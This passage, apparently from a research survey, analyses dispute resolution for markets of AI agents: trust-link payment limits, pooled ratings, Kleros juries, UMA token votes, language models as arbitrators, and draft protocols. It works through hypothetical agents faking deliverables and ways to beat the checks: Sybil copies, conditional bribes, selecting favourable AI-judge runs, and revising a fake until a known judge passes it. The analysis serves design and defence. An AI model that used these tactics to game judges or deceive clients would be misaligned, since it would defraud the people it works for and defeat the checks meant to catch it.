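Cheng and Friedman treat the reports as a network, in which a link from one agent to another represents a rating or an amount of trust. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the agents are. Taking the average rating is one example. They proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except a trivial one that ranks all agents equally.

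In the proof, the attacker copies the whole market. Suppose there are 100 agents and the attacker ranks last. It registers 100 new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The two halves of the network now have the same pattern, so a symmetric rule must give the best agent and its copy the same score. The attacker owns that copy, so it has moved from last place to a tie for first. An attacker could afford to do this at the prices in the ERC-8004 registries.

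A rule can avoid the theorem by starting from particular agents. For example, a client might count only trust that reaches a worker through a chain of links from agents the client already trusts. No honest agent has a link to the attacker's copy, so every agent in the copy scores zero, however highly they rate one another. But different clients may then get different scores for the same worker, and somebody has to choose the starting agents.

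### Limiting how much a cheat can take

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, uses this idea. Every link has a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent is willing to risk on another. A client can pay a worker 100 only if links with at least 100 of free capacity lead from the client to the worker. The payment goes through immediately, and the system reserves that capacity until the client gives feedback.

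Positive feedback frees the capacity the payment used and adds a direct link worth 100 from the client to the worker. Negative feedback destroys that capacity. If the client gives neutral feedback or none before the deadline, this only frees the capacity.

Money from honest agents can reach a group of cheats only through links that honest agents have extended to the group. If two such links each have a capacity of 10, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. The cheats can create more identities and give each other links worth 1,000, but the limit remains 20. When Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 fake identities to test networks, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simpler policies, which turned total positive feedback into a spending limit, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold.

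Zhang and colleagues assume a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, as the starting point for trust. A new worker gets its first capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. If it pays 100 for 100 of capacity and then fakes one analysis, the fraud only earns back the fee. An honest newcomer pays the same fee but can use the capacity again after every successful job.

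The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A cheat can do honest jobs first to build up links, then fake a larger job. If clients don't notice the fake before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the cheat can repeat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The second is serious for work like the shop analysis, where a convincing fake might go unnoticed for months.

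Malicious clients have to pay honest workers before they can use up honest agents' capacity with false complaints. If a payment can pass through at most ten links, each unit they have paid can destroy at most nine units of honest capacity. A client can't make money from a false complaint because the worker keeps the payment, but this also means that a client that received a fake doesn't get its money back.

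The system can also reject honest trades. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. For 44% of the payments they tried, no combination of links had enough capacity. Even with the loosest limits on routes, the system admitted only half of all payments. With the same limits, it admitted every payment on an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each. The method therefore seems better suited to an established market than to the sparse ones that exist now.

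### Pooling what agents have seen

Other designs let every agent rate the services it has used and rely on honest raters to outnumber the liars. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built one such service, Cairn, in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). Agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rate it from 0 to 1 afterward.

Cairn avoids strong conclusions from a few ratings. It computes a mean *μ* that starts at 0.5, and a confidence *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total weight of the ratings so far. The published score is

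*cμ* + (1 − *c*)/2

A single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. But ten such ratings in quick succession lower it to about 0.18, even if one actor wrote them all. Writing ratings requires a key, but that helps only if one actor can't easily get many keys.

Ratings lose half their weight every three days. This is sensible for tools that break and get repaired, which are Cairn's main concern, but it weakens deterrence. If a worker fakes an analysis and then waits two weeks, its bad ratings lose about 96% of their weight.

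Chard and colleagues simulated agents that called on one another and rated the results, with some agents lying about what happened. When the raters were honest, the final scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. The system also caught agents that behaved well at first and then started giving wrong answers in 95% of cases. Scores remained useful while most raters were honest, but as the share of dishonest raters neared half, the system began to wrongly flag almost every honest agent. An actor with enough Sybil identities can reach that share, and in the ERC-8004 registries most reviewers were already under suspicion.

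How well the system identified liars also depended on how clients used the scores. It identified them almost perfectly when agents picked partners at random, but it identified hardly any when agents refused to deal with anyone scoring below 0.5, because nobody tested the low-rated agents again and the old evidence faded. Avoiding badly rated workers protects each client, but if every client does so, they get no new evidence about those workers.

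These results assume that an agent can tell whether a call succeeded. In the simulation, an answer is either correct or wrong, and honest raters always know which. A client who received a convincing fake of the shop analysis wouldn't know it was fake, and would honestly rate it 1. Honest clients would then add misleading ratings to those from liars.

When success isn't visible, somebody has to judge it. In a second test, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate nearly 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its ratings barely correlated with the votes the agents had received on the site, so popularity was a poor guide to quality. A second model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first, but the two differed most on comments of middling quality. Contract disputes are also most likely over work of middling quality, so a market that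 uses an AI rater instead of an AI judge still has the judge's weaknesses.

*AgentReputation* proposes records that would at least make the quality of the judging visible. Each entry would state how someone checked the work, whether by scanning code, running tests or asking an expert, and would count for more if the check was harder to fool. Each agent would have a separate record for every type of task. No experiments support the design. It suggests random assignment and independent second checks to stop agents and checkers from colluding, but otherwise leaves that problem open. The design is best understood as a way to store verdicts, because someone still has to judge the work.

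### What each method can settle

The table applies these methods to the three kinds of dispute that the shop analysis can produce.

| Method | Facts a program can check | Results that can be recomputed | Quality or interpretation | What participants still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with a third party on call | Yes | Only if the third party reruns the work | No | That the third party is honest and responds |
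| Exchange with no third party | No, it assumes the items are right | No | No | That the other side cheats only by going silent, and the estimate of its computing power |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes, at very high cost | No | The cryptography, the input data and the agreed program |
| Refereed computation | Yes | Yes, if the result repeats | No | That at least one of the agents running it is honest |
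| Trust links | No, but they limit losses | No, but they limit losses | No, but they limit losses | The starting agents, and clients' ability to recognise bad work |
| Pooled ratings | No, but they warn later clients | No, but they warn later clients | Only as well as the raters can judge | That most raters are honest and competent |

Refereed computation comes closest to replacing the judge, because it can show that the worker invented its estimates and leaves very little to the referee's discretion. None of these methods can settle whether the shops that closed in June belonged in the analysis, and that dispute still needs a judge.

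## Deciding by many: staked juries and token votes

The parties to a dispute about quality or interpretation can put it to several jurors instead of one judge and follow the majority. Bribing one juror is then not enough to decide the case, and the others can outvote a juror who misread the contract. But jurors who are strangers to the parties need a reason to read the evidence. The best-known systems pay jurors who vote with the majority and fine those who don't.

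### How Kleros reaches a verdict

Kleros is a court system made of smart contracts on Ethereum. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe how it works. Two parties opt in when they write their contract, which names a court, the number of jurors and the possible rulings. The rulings needn't be all or nothing. In a dispute over a badly made website, jurors could refund the client, pay the programmer, or give the programmer another week. A case goes through these steps:

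1. People who want to serve as jurors stake PNK, the system's own token, in a court that suits their skills.
2. When a dispute arises, the parties submit evidence and the system draws jurors at random. A juror's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, and a juror drawn twice has two votes.
3. Each juror submits a hash of its vote combined with a random number, which hides the vote from the other jurors.
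4. After the deadline, jurors publish their votes and random numbers, and the contract checks them against the hashes. A juror that fails to publish loses at least as much as one that voted for the losing side.
5. The loser can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one.
6. When the appeals end, jurors who voted against the final ruling lose a deposit taken from their stake. In each round, those who voted for it share that round's fees and lost deposits.

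A Kleros juror loses its deposit just for disagreeing with the final ruling, whereas a single judge loses its stake only if someone shows that it was corrupt. Kleros therefore doesn't need anyone to judge its jurors, but an honest juror with a minority view pays the same fine as one that took a bribe.

Appeals quickly become expensive. If each juror costs 5, a first jury of three costs 15, and the next three appeals cost 35, 75 and 155. In a dispute over 100, the third appeal costs more than the job. Outsiders can pay a party's appeal fees in return for a share of the other side's deposit if that party wins.

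Appeals also tend to move a case to a more general court, whose jurors may know less about the subject. Kleros tells jurors in its most general court to uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to assess the case and see no sign of an attack.

Kleros has had real cases, but not many. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2024), in *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum*, count more than 1,500 since 2019. Aragon Court, which works the same way, had settled fewer than 50.

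### Paying jurors to read the evidence

A juror can save time by guessing. Lesaege and colleagues work out when this fails to pay. Let *F* be the fee per juror, *D* the deposit, *E* the cost of studying the case, and *n* the number of jurors. A juror that studies the case votes for the winning side with probability *a*, and one that guesses does so with probability *g*. If the other jurors all study the case, then studying is profitable and guessing isn't when

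(*F* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>) − *D* − *E* > 0 > (*g*/*a*)(*F* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>) − *D*

Suppose three jurors earn a fee of 5 each, studying the case costs 3, and a careful juror is on the winning side 80% of the time. If a guess is right half the time, any deposit between about 8 and 245 works. If the court sides with workers in 70% of its cases, a juror can be right 70% of the time by always voting for the worker without reading anything, so the deposit has to be at least 33. If a guess is right 80% of the time, no deposit works, because reading the evidence no longer gives a juror any advantage. An AI juror that has learned how its court usually rules might guess nearly that well.

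### Truth as the obvious answer

A juror's pay depends on how the other jurors vote, so the system works only if jurors expect one another to vote for the truth. This idea comes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon. The booth was a better choice than other places only because people expected others to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Jurors who can't coordinate may likewise expect one another to choose the truth.

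But jurors who all vote for the same falsehood earn as much as jurors who all vote for the truth. The Ethereum Foundation's *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) compares two votes that the protocol cannot tell apart, both ending 80 to 20 for answer B. In the first, B is true and a fifth of the voters are corrupt. In the second, A is true and four fifths are corrupt.

Hochgürtel (2026) argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that many disputes have no focal point, since parties would usually settle if the right answer were obvious. When a focal point does exist, it may be a shared prejudice or misunderstanding, which Hochgürtel calls a phony focal point. Jurors who expect the others to hold that view have a reason to vote for it. In the shop analysis, an expert juror might see that leaving out the closed shops was correct, but expect the other jurors to notice only that some shops are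 missing. The expert would then earn more by voting to convict an honest worker.

*Kleros*, an online article in which the project answered an earlier critic, argues that jurors who think independently should be able to recognise the fairer option because they have evidence and rules to apply, unlike people picking an arbitrary meeting place. This is reasonable when the contract is clear, but less convincing when the dispute is about what the contract means. The possibility of appeal partly protects an expert juror, because it earns a reward if a later jury agrees with it, but later jurors may be less expert.

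Past rulings could also become focal points. In Kleros' *The Law Merchant and Private Justice*, Barry Weingast, who co-developed the law merchant model, doubted that Kleros had a way to treat similar cases alike. The interviewer replied that regularities would emerge as each court decided more cases. That would make verdicts easier to predict, but if an early jury decided the question of closed shops badly, later jurors would have a financial reason to repeat its mistake.

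### Answers that stand unless someone objects

UMA is a blockchain protocol that decides disputed bets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on elections, sports and other events. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. A challenger must also post a bond. If the dispute goes to a vote, anyone who holds UMA's token can take part, not just a randomly drawn jury, and votes count in proportion to tokens held.

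The contract design by Tomašev and colleagues also lets a result stand unless someone objects. This saves money when most answers are right, since nobody pays for a vote, but it relies on somebody checking the answer in time. Traders on both sides of a bet have a reason to check, but usually only the client has a reason to check a shop analysis.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a disputed market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. It drew more than $200 million in trades. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. The token holders voted "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" complained that a few large holders controlled the vote, but UMA's co-founder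 Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated it.

A larger dispute arose in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The decision rested with token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. Because the holders were anonymous, traders couldn't check whether those nine had bets of their own.

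Some losing bettors have gone to ordinary courts. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reports that two investors sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin. The market resolved to "No", although the plaintiffs say Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing. A day later, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported on what appears to be the same lawsuit, which alleges that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation. If the filing says what the plaintiffs claim, vague wording is a less likely explanation for this dispute than for the one about the suit.

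Courts may not help the winners either. More than 170 jurisdictions enforce arbitrators' awards under a 1958 treaty, and Kleros says its process fits within legally binding arbitration. Hochgürtel argues that neither Kleros nor UMA produces such awards, because their voters predict a majority instead of reasoning toward the right answer. If courts agree, winners in either system could collect only what the contract itself can pay out.

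### Language models and the token vote

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce UMA's decisions. Among 140,582 Polymarket events, they found 558 disputed ones, 259 of which had a final outcome. They gave five models the market's rules and told them to search the web only for information from before the decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

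| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A model can agree with the official outcome and still be wrong. If the token holders were wrong about the suit, a model that said "No" was also wrong but counted as a success. Suppose the official outcomes were right 90% of the time and every question had two possible answers. A model that agreed with 89.6% of them could be right anywhere from about 80% to almost 100% of the time, depending on whether it disagreed with the right outcomes or the wrong ones.

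The study may also overstate how well models can replace a vote. The models were only instructed to limit their searches, so a model could have come across the outcome anyway. In the history that Wen and colleagues give as typical, one dispute is followed by a new proposal and a resolution, so some of the 259 outcomes may have come from a second proposal that nobody challenged.

The models were much worse at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. On an equal mix of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time from the rules alone, and GPT-4o only 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording of the rules. If contracts between agents are similar in this respect, reading them beforehand won't reliably show which ones will need a jury.

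### When more jurors help

Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time and jurors make mistakes independently. A jury of three that decides by majority is right if all three jurors are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The jury is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a jury of five is right 94.2% of the time.

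If the jurors are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help. Real jurors probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. The last column of the table assumes that jurors share one reading of the evidence in half of all cases and err independently in the other half.

| Jurors | Independent errors | Identical errors | Shared reading in half of cases |
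|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80% | 87.1% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 80% | 88.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 80% | 89.8% |

With errors shared in half of the cases, no number of jurors can raise accuracy above 90%.

Several independent jurors could deter manipulation where one poor judge would not. With the inaccurate judge from the earlier examples and clients who dispute half of all work, the left side of the deterrence condition is 20, and it has to exceed 40. Three such judges voting independently would raise it to about 30, five to about 37 and seven to about 42, which is just enough to deter the fake.

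However, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single juror when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. In one of Jin and Chen's code-review tests, GPT-4o rejected 73% of sound work. Three independent jurors with that error rate would rule against an honest worker 82% of the time.

Wen and colleagues' results show that running the same model three times adds little. Qwen Max disagreed with the final outcome in 28 of 259 cases, but its three runs differed from each other in only 10. All three runs must therefore have disagreed with the outcome in at least 18 cases. If each run had disagreed independently 11% of the time, the expected number of such cases would be less than one.

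The accuracy of a jury of different models depends on how often they make the same mistake. Wen and colleagues report only each model's total, which doesn't show this overlap. If the three best models disagreed with the outcomes independently of one another, their majority would match about 97% of outcomes. If they disagreed with largely the same outcomes, it would match about 89%, no better than the best of them alone. The code-review results suggest that different models can at least err in the same direction, because all five rejected far too much correct code.

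Paying jurors for agreement could make this worse. Suppose two of three AI jurors use the same model, which is right 80% of the time. The third can use that model too, or a better one that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently. It would always vote with the majority if it used the shared model, but only 74% of the time if it used the better one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so it earns more by using the worse model. Drawing jurors at random by stake doesn't prevent this, because three stakes with different owners can still belong to users of the same model.

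### Buying seats on the jury

An attacker gains nothing by registering many Sybil jurors when selection depends on stake, but it can buy more stake. The table shows how often the attacker would have a majority of seats in a random draw.

| Attacker's share of the stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |

Appeals to larger juries therefore protect against an attacker with a minority of the stake, but help an attacker with a majority. Under UMA's token vote, an attacker with more than half of the votes cast always wins. Under Kleros, an attacker can win with less than half if the contract offers several similar rulings. For example, if four honest jurors split evenly between refunding 60 and 65, three dishonest jurors can win by voting to pay the worker in full.

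Lesaege and colleagues plan another defence against Sybil jurors, requiring each juror to register as a distinct human and allowing one vote per person. This would exclude AI agents as jurors, although a registered person could still ask a model how to vote.

They argue that an attacker trying to buy half the tokens might not find enough for sale, and that the price would rise as the attacker bought them. The other holders could also fork the system, which means starting a second copy with the disputed ruling reversed. If users moved to the honest copy, few people would want the attacker's tokens. In 2021 Kleros had no formal mechanism for this, so its users would have had to organise it themselves. A fork could help deter attackers from taking over the court, but it wouldn't return the money to the client who lost the original case.

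Bribing token holders may cost much less than buying them out. Lesaege and colleagues argue that bribes would have to make up for the fall in the token's price that a successful attack would cause. But Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows that bribes to blockchain miners, who confirm transactions, can be far smaller than the miners' losses, because a small miner hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on others.

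The same reasoning should apply to token votes. Suppose 10,000 people each hold tokens worth 1,000, and a corrupt verdict would halve the price. The 5,000 or so voters the attacker needs would together lose 2.5 million. But if one voter's choice changes the attack's chance of success by only one in a thousand, accepting a bribe costs that voter an expected 0.50. Bribes totalling about 2,500 would be enough, apart from any deposits the voters might lose. If nine people hold half the votes, each has much more to lose, but the attacker needs to persuade only nine people.

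### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the briber pays only if the bribe fails. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the worker has faked the shop analysis, and seven jurors will vote on the dispute. Each juror earns 5 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The worker sets up a smart contract that will pay 6 to every juror who votes for the worker, but only if the worker loses.

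| One juror's income | It votes for the client | It votes for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the client | 5 | 6 |
| Most others vote for the worker | 0 | 5 |

However the others vote, a juror earns 1 or 5 more by voting for the worker. If all seven follow their own interest, the worker wins and owes them nothing. Jurors don't need to believe the attack will succeed, because the worker compensates them if it fails.

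The worker needs enough money for jurors to believe its promise. If it loses, at most three of the seven jurors will have voted for it, so 18 is enough, compared with the 200 that a conviction would cost it.

Similar automated bribes already exist as code. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that bribe Ethereum's validators, who put up stakes to confirm transactions. One contract pays validators to leave the network, and the paper calculates the best offer as 9.23 ether each, or about $34,000. These contracts target validators, but they show that a briber can make a credible offer to people they have never met.

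### Making the bribe more expensive

Deposits increase the amount the briber has to promise. If a juror who votes against the majority also loses 20, the bribe has to be 26 instead of 6, and the worker needs 78 in reserve. Buterin favours large deposits, with more money at stake when the vote is close. The briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, so deposits deter mainly bribers who lack capital or doubt that they will win.

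Buterin considers two other defences and finds problems with both. In the first, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the previous round, so the attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. But if jurors expect the attacker to control some distant round, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker now. In the second, voters agree that 51% will vote for the truth while 49% collect the bribe. But each voter in the 51% would earn more by switching, and once enough of them did, the attacker would win.

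A failed bribe can be costly. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that the client can try to make the worker's bribe fail by offering a conditional bribe for the opposite verdict. The two sides may then keep raising their offers. The winner pays nothing, while the loser may owe bribes to almost half of the voters. The bidding makes attacks riskier when the opponent's wealth is unknown, but it favours whoever has more money to lock up, regardless of who is right. As with bribes to a single judge, the worker can usually outbid the client.

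Appeals help more, especially when the jurors on the winning side share the fees and lost deposits. Suppose six of the seven jurors accept the bribe of 26, and the last considers voting for the client. If a larger jury later overturns the verdict, voting for the client earns that juror all the fees and six deposits, or 35 + 120 = 155, while joining the others earns it 6, the bribe minus its lost deposit. If the verdict stands, voting for the client loses it 20, while joining the others earns it 5. Voting for the client is therefore better whenever the juror thinks the chance of a reversal is above about 14%.

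The worker can respond by promising a larger bribe. It would have to offer more than 175 to win over a juror that is certain of a reversal, or more than 1,225 for all seven jurors. It would then face a jury of 15. This is a strong defence for a job worth 100, provided somebody pays for the appeal. The defence is weaker if a briber can use one vote to settle hundreds of millions in bets.

Lesaege and colleagues tested such a bribe in a Kleros pilot called Doges on Trial but leave the results to a separate paper. Buterin points out that cryptocurrency mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, possibly because enough people behave honestly anyway. AI jurors could be less reliable, because an agent that searches for the best-paid vote would probably find a bribe that some human jurors would never hear about.

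### Votes that jurors can't prove

A briber has to know how each juror voted. Kleros hides votes only until the deadline, after which anyone can see who earned the bribe. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman instead build on MACI, where jurors encrypt their votes so that only a coordinator can read them. The coordinator counts them and publishes a cryptographic proof that the count is correct.

A juror can also secretly replace the key it uses to vote. If it shows the briber an encrypted vote for the worker, the briber can't tell whether that vote counted or the juror had already switched keys. The juror could take the money and vote for the client, so a bribe that depends on individual votes is no longer worth offering.

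However, the jurors now have to trust the coordinator. The proof is meant to prevent the coordinator from inventing a result, but the coordinator can still reveal how jurors voted. A coordinator working with the briber could confirm which jurors had voted as they were paid to.

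## One judge or many: how the arrangements compare, and designs that combine them

Even a jury that votes in secret has to trust a coordinator, so adding voters changes who must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. The people running a market still have to decide how much to spend on a dispute and whom to trust with the final decision. The table compares three arrangements, using the shop analysis and earlier figures where they apply.

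| | Single judge | Staked jury | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a case | 5, if the fee is 5% of the price | 15 for three jurors at 5 each, and 35 for a first appeal | Up to 40 for a rerun; a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation |
| Delay | As long as one judge takes | Two stages of voting, repeated on appeal | As long as a rerun takes |
| Disputes it can settle | Any | Any, if the contract lists the possible rulings | Checkable facts and repeatable results |
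| Cost of corrupting the outcome | More than 95 for a judge with that much in future fees and certain exposure; almost nothing for a new judge with no stake | A reserve of 18 to 78 for seven jurors, which the briber keeps if the bribe works | Control of every agent that runs the job |
| Correction of errors | None, unless the contract allows an appeal | Appeals to larger juries | Anyone with the data can repeat the disputed step |
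| Who sees the evidence | One outsider | Every juror | The agent that reruns the job; a proof can keep the data hidden |
| Consistency | In one test, an AI judge gave the same verdict eight times out of eight in 91.1% of cases | Varies with the jurors drawn | Complete, if the program repeats exactly |
| Who answers for a wrong verdict | The judge's operator, if anyone can identify it | Nobody, though jurors in the minority lose deposits even when they are right | Nobody, because the parties chose the test |

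Adding judges doesn't always make corruption more expensive, because how much each judge can lose matters more than how many there are. A single judge with a lot of future business at stake may refuse a bribe that seven occasional jurors would accept.

The sources give few measured delays. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes deadlines of four hours for AI judges and a day for human ones, but these are targets.

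Because a jury costs more than a judge, it makes sense to save it for appeals. If a judge costs 5 and one case in ten is appealed to a jury of seven that costs 35, the average case costs 8.50. Starting every case with three jurors costs 15 per case. Most of the combined designs are meant to save money in a similar way, by using cheaper steps first.

### Decentralised records and decentralised judgment

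Putting a verdict on a blockchain makes it hard to alter but doesn't change who made it. In CardZero's system, for example, thousands of computers store one account's opinion. The judge can't quietly rewrite an old verdict, and new clients can read it without asking the judge, but the registry also preserves mistaken verdicts.

*Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) points out that a blockchain can prove which key signed something but not who owns the key, so a public verdict doesn't show whether the judge's account belongs to the client.

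A market could also do the reverse, drawing jurors at random but keeping their votes on a company's server. Many people would then decide each case, but everyone would have to trust the company not to lose or change the verdicts.

### Bonded work, then a panel

In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the worker has posted a stake and the client a matching bond by the time a dispute begins. If the contract can't settle the dispute automatically, the case goes to a panel of human experts or AI agents, whose ruling releases or forfeits the locked money.

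Most jobs would never need a panel. Schwartzbach's result suggests that a bond equal to the price should deter false complaints as long as the panel is right more often than wrong. But a client who can't afford the bond can't object. Tomašev and colleagues worry more generally that safety could become "a luxury good" when careful checking is expensive.

Participants still have to trust the panel to judge quality, and they have to trust whoever chooses its members. The paper, which only proposes this procedure, calls the panels decentralised, but its description of the dispute stage doesn't explain how members are chosen. If an error is found after the objection period, the worker keeps the money but its reputation record gets worse. Someone would have to judge these late claims too, with power only over the record.

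### Judges named in advance

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) is a draft that Stone submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed Stone's.

Before an agent starts trading, its owner signs a document that names a pool of judges, the governing law and the fees. If the client stays silent for a set period after delivery, the worker gets paid. Software settles disputes about facts such as an invalid signature or a purchase outside the agent's authority. For disputes about quality, a verifiable random draw picks judges from the pool, so neither side can choose them. The judges must look up earlier rulings on similar contracts and follow them or explain the difference. The loser can appeal once, to a panel of five.

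In Stone's worked example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a client who meant Portland, Oregon. The order didn't name the state, so the panel returns $175 to the client and pays $75 to the seller. The client also loses half of its $25 filing fee. This seems fairer than the all-or-nothing verdict that *ERC-8183* would require.

Participants have to trust SwarmSync, Stone's company, to fill the pool. The random draw doesn't protect them if one operator controls many of the judges. An operator that controlled 40% of a large pool would have a majority on about 35% of three-judge panels. Stone acknowledges this risk and leaves a decentralised pool for a later version.

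The draft also contradicts itself about judges who miss the deadline. Its table lists a refund for the client, but its text recommends holding the money and appointing new judges. The text's rule is better, because an automatic refund rewards a client whose judge does nothing.

The panels' workload would depend on how precisely clients write their orders. Stone mentions a target of settling over 90% of disputes automatically but warns that the protocol can't guarantee it. The draft includes two dissenting estimates of the chance that a typical order contains good enough checks, one of 35–45% and one of 25%. These are guesses, and Stone wants a 90-day trial before anyone relies on the system.

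### A common format for disputes

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), another individual IETF draft, standardises the messages that agents would use to file a claim, respond, submit evidence and receive a decision. The parties choose how the decision is made, such as by arbitration or expert determination, and a panel can include both people and AI models. A public directory lists the available judges and can include the results of bias audits.

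The parties have to trust the dispute service, which runs the case and keeps the log. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect later changes. But the service could rewrite the log from the beginning, so each party needs its own copy. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs what the draft calls the first production deployment. This version of the draft expired in April 2026.

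### Writing the AI judge into the contract

*RFC*, a 2026 proposal on the Ethereum developers' forum, would have the client and worker agree before the job starts on the judge's exact models and prompts, the number of runs, the evidence that counts, and who wins if the models can't decide. Either side could then run the judge before starting a dispute. A worker could find out that its analysis would fail and correct it, and a client could see that a complaint had no chance.

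A commenter soon showed that the first version didn't specify how to combine a judge's confidence figures from repeated runs. Its sample contract used three judges with five runs each, and applied a default rule when a judge's confidence was below 0.7. The commenter constructed a case in which one judge's figures had an average of 0.81 and a median of 0.69. A program using the average would pay the worker, and one using the median would refund the client, even though both followed the contract.

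The second version ignores the judges' stated confidence and requires them to be unanimous. If they disagree about a requirement, the party with the burden of proof loses that point. Suppose three judges assess a contract with one requirement. Each is as reliable as the accurate judge in the earlier examples, and they make mistakes independently.

| Burden of proof | Honest workers who lose | Cheats who lose |
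|---|---|---|
| On the worker | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| On the client | 0.1% | 72.9% |

A reputation record should keep these default rulings separate from findings of fault. A contract can order a refund when the evidence is inconclusive, as another comment in the thread explains, but the refund doesn't establish that the client was right.

Another commenter asked what would stop the person running the judge from doing twenty runs and submitting the five that suit them best. Suppose the model wrongly approves a certain fake in one run out of ten, and a majority of five runs decides. If the model is run only five times, the fake is approved less than 1% of the time, but someone who can choose five runs from twenty can get it approved 32% of the time. The developers are considering numbering the permitted runs in advance and having the model's host sign the results. The parties would then have to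 trust the host not to sign two results for the same run.

A worker who knows the judge's model and prompts can also keep revising a fake until it passes. Hiding the prompts would make this harder, but it would also stop honest workers from testing their work.

The model may also be unavailable by the time a dispute arises, so the proposal now requires a fallback. So far the proposal exists only as a draft and a program that checks whether a contract specifies everything it should.

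### The American Arbitration Association's protocol

On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which provides private arbitration, and the company Integra Ledger released the Legal Context Protocol. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent retrieves the terms of a deal before paying and checks them against a hash. The hash is stored with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove which terms applied, including any choice of law and judge.

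The protocol doesn't decide whether the work was good, and the AAA states that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. For the shop analysis, it could prove that the order included the words "last year", but not whether those words meant the financial year. The parties still have to trust whoever they chose to decide that. The specification and reference code are public. Cejvan (2026), in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, lists Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors, but the launch announcements don't report how many transactions use the protocol.

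The AAA also uses an AI judge, though not for disputes between agents. Law360 reported that the AAA launched an "AI Arbitrator" in late 2025 for construction disputes of up to $25,000 that the parties argue only in writing. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator approves or changes it before it becomes final. The AAA expects savings to start at 35–45%.

The parties therefore trust a named person as well as a model. How much the person adds depends on how carefully they read the model's draft. Tomašev and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for decisions they don't really control, and a busy arbitrator who approves nearly every draft would be close to that position.

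### Circle's planned arbitrators

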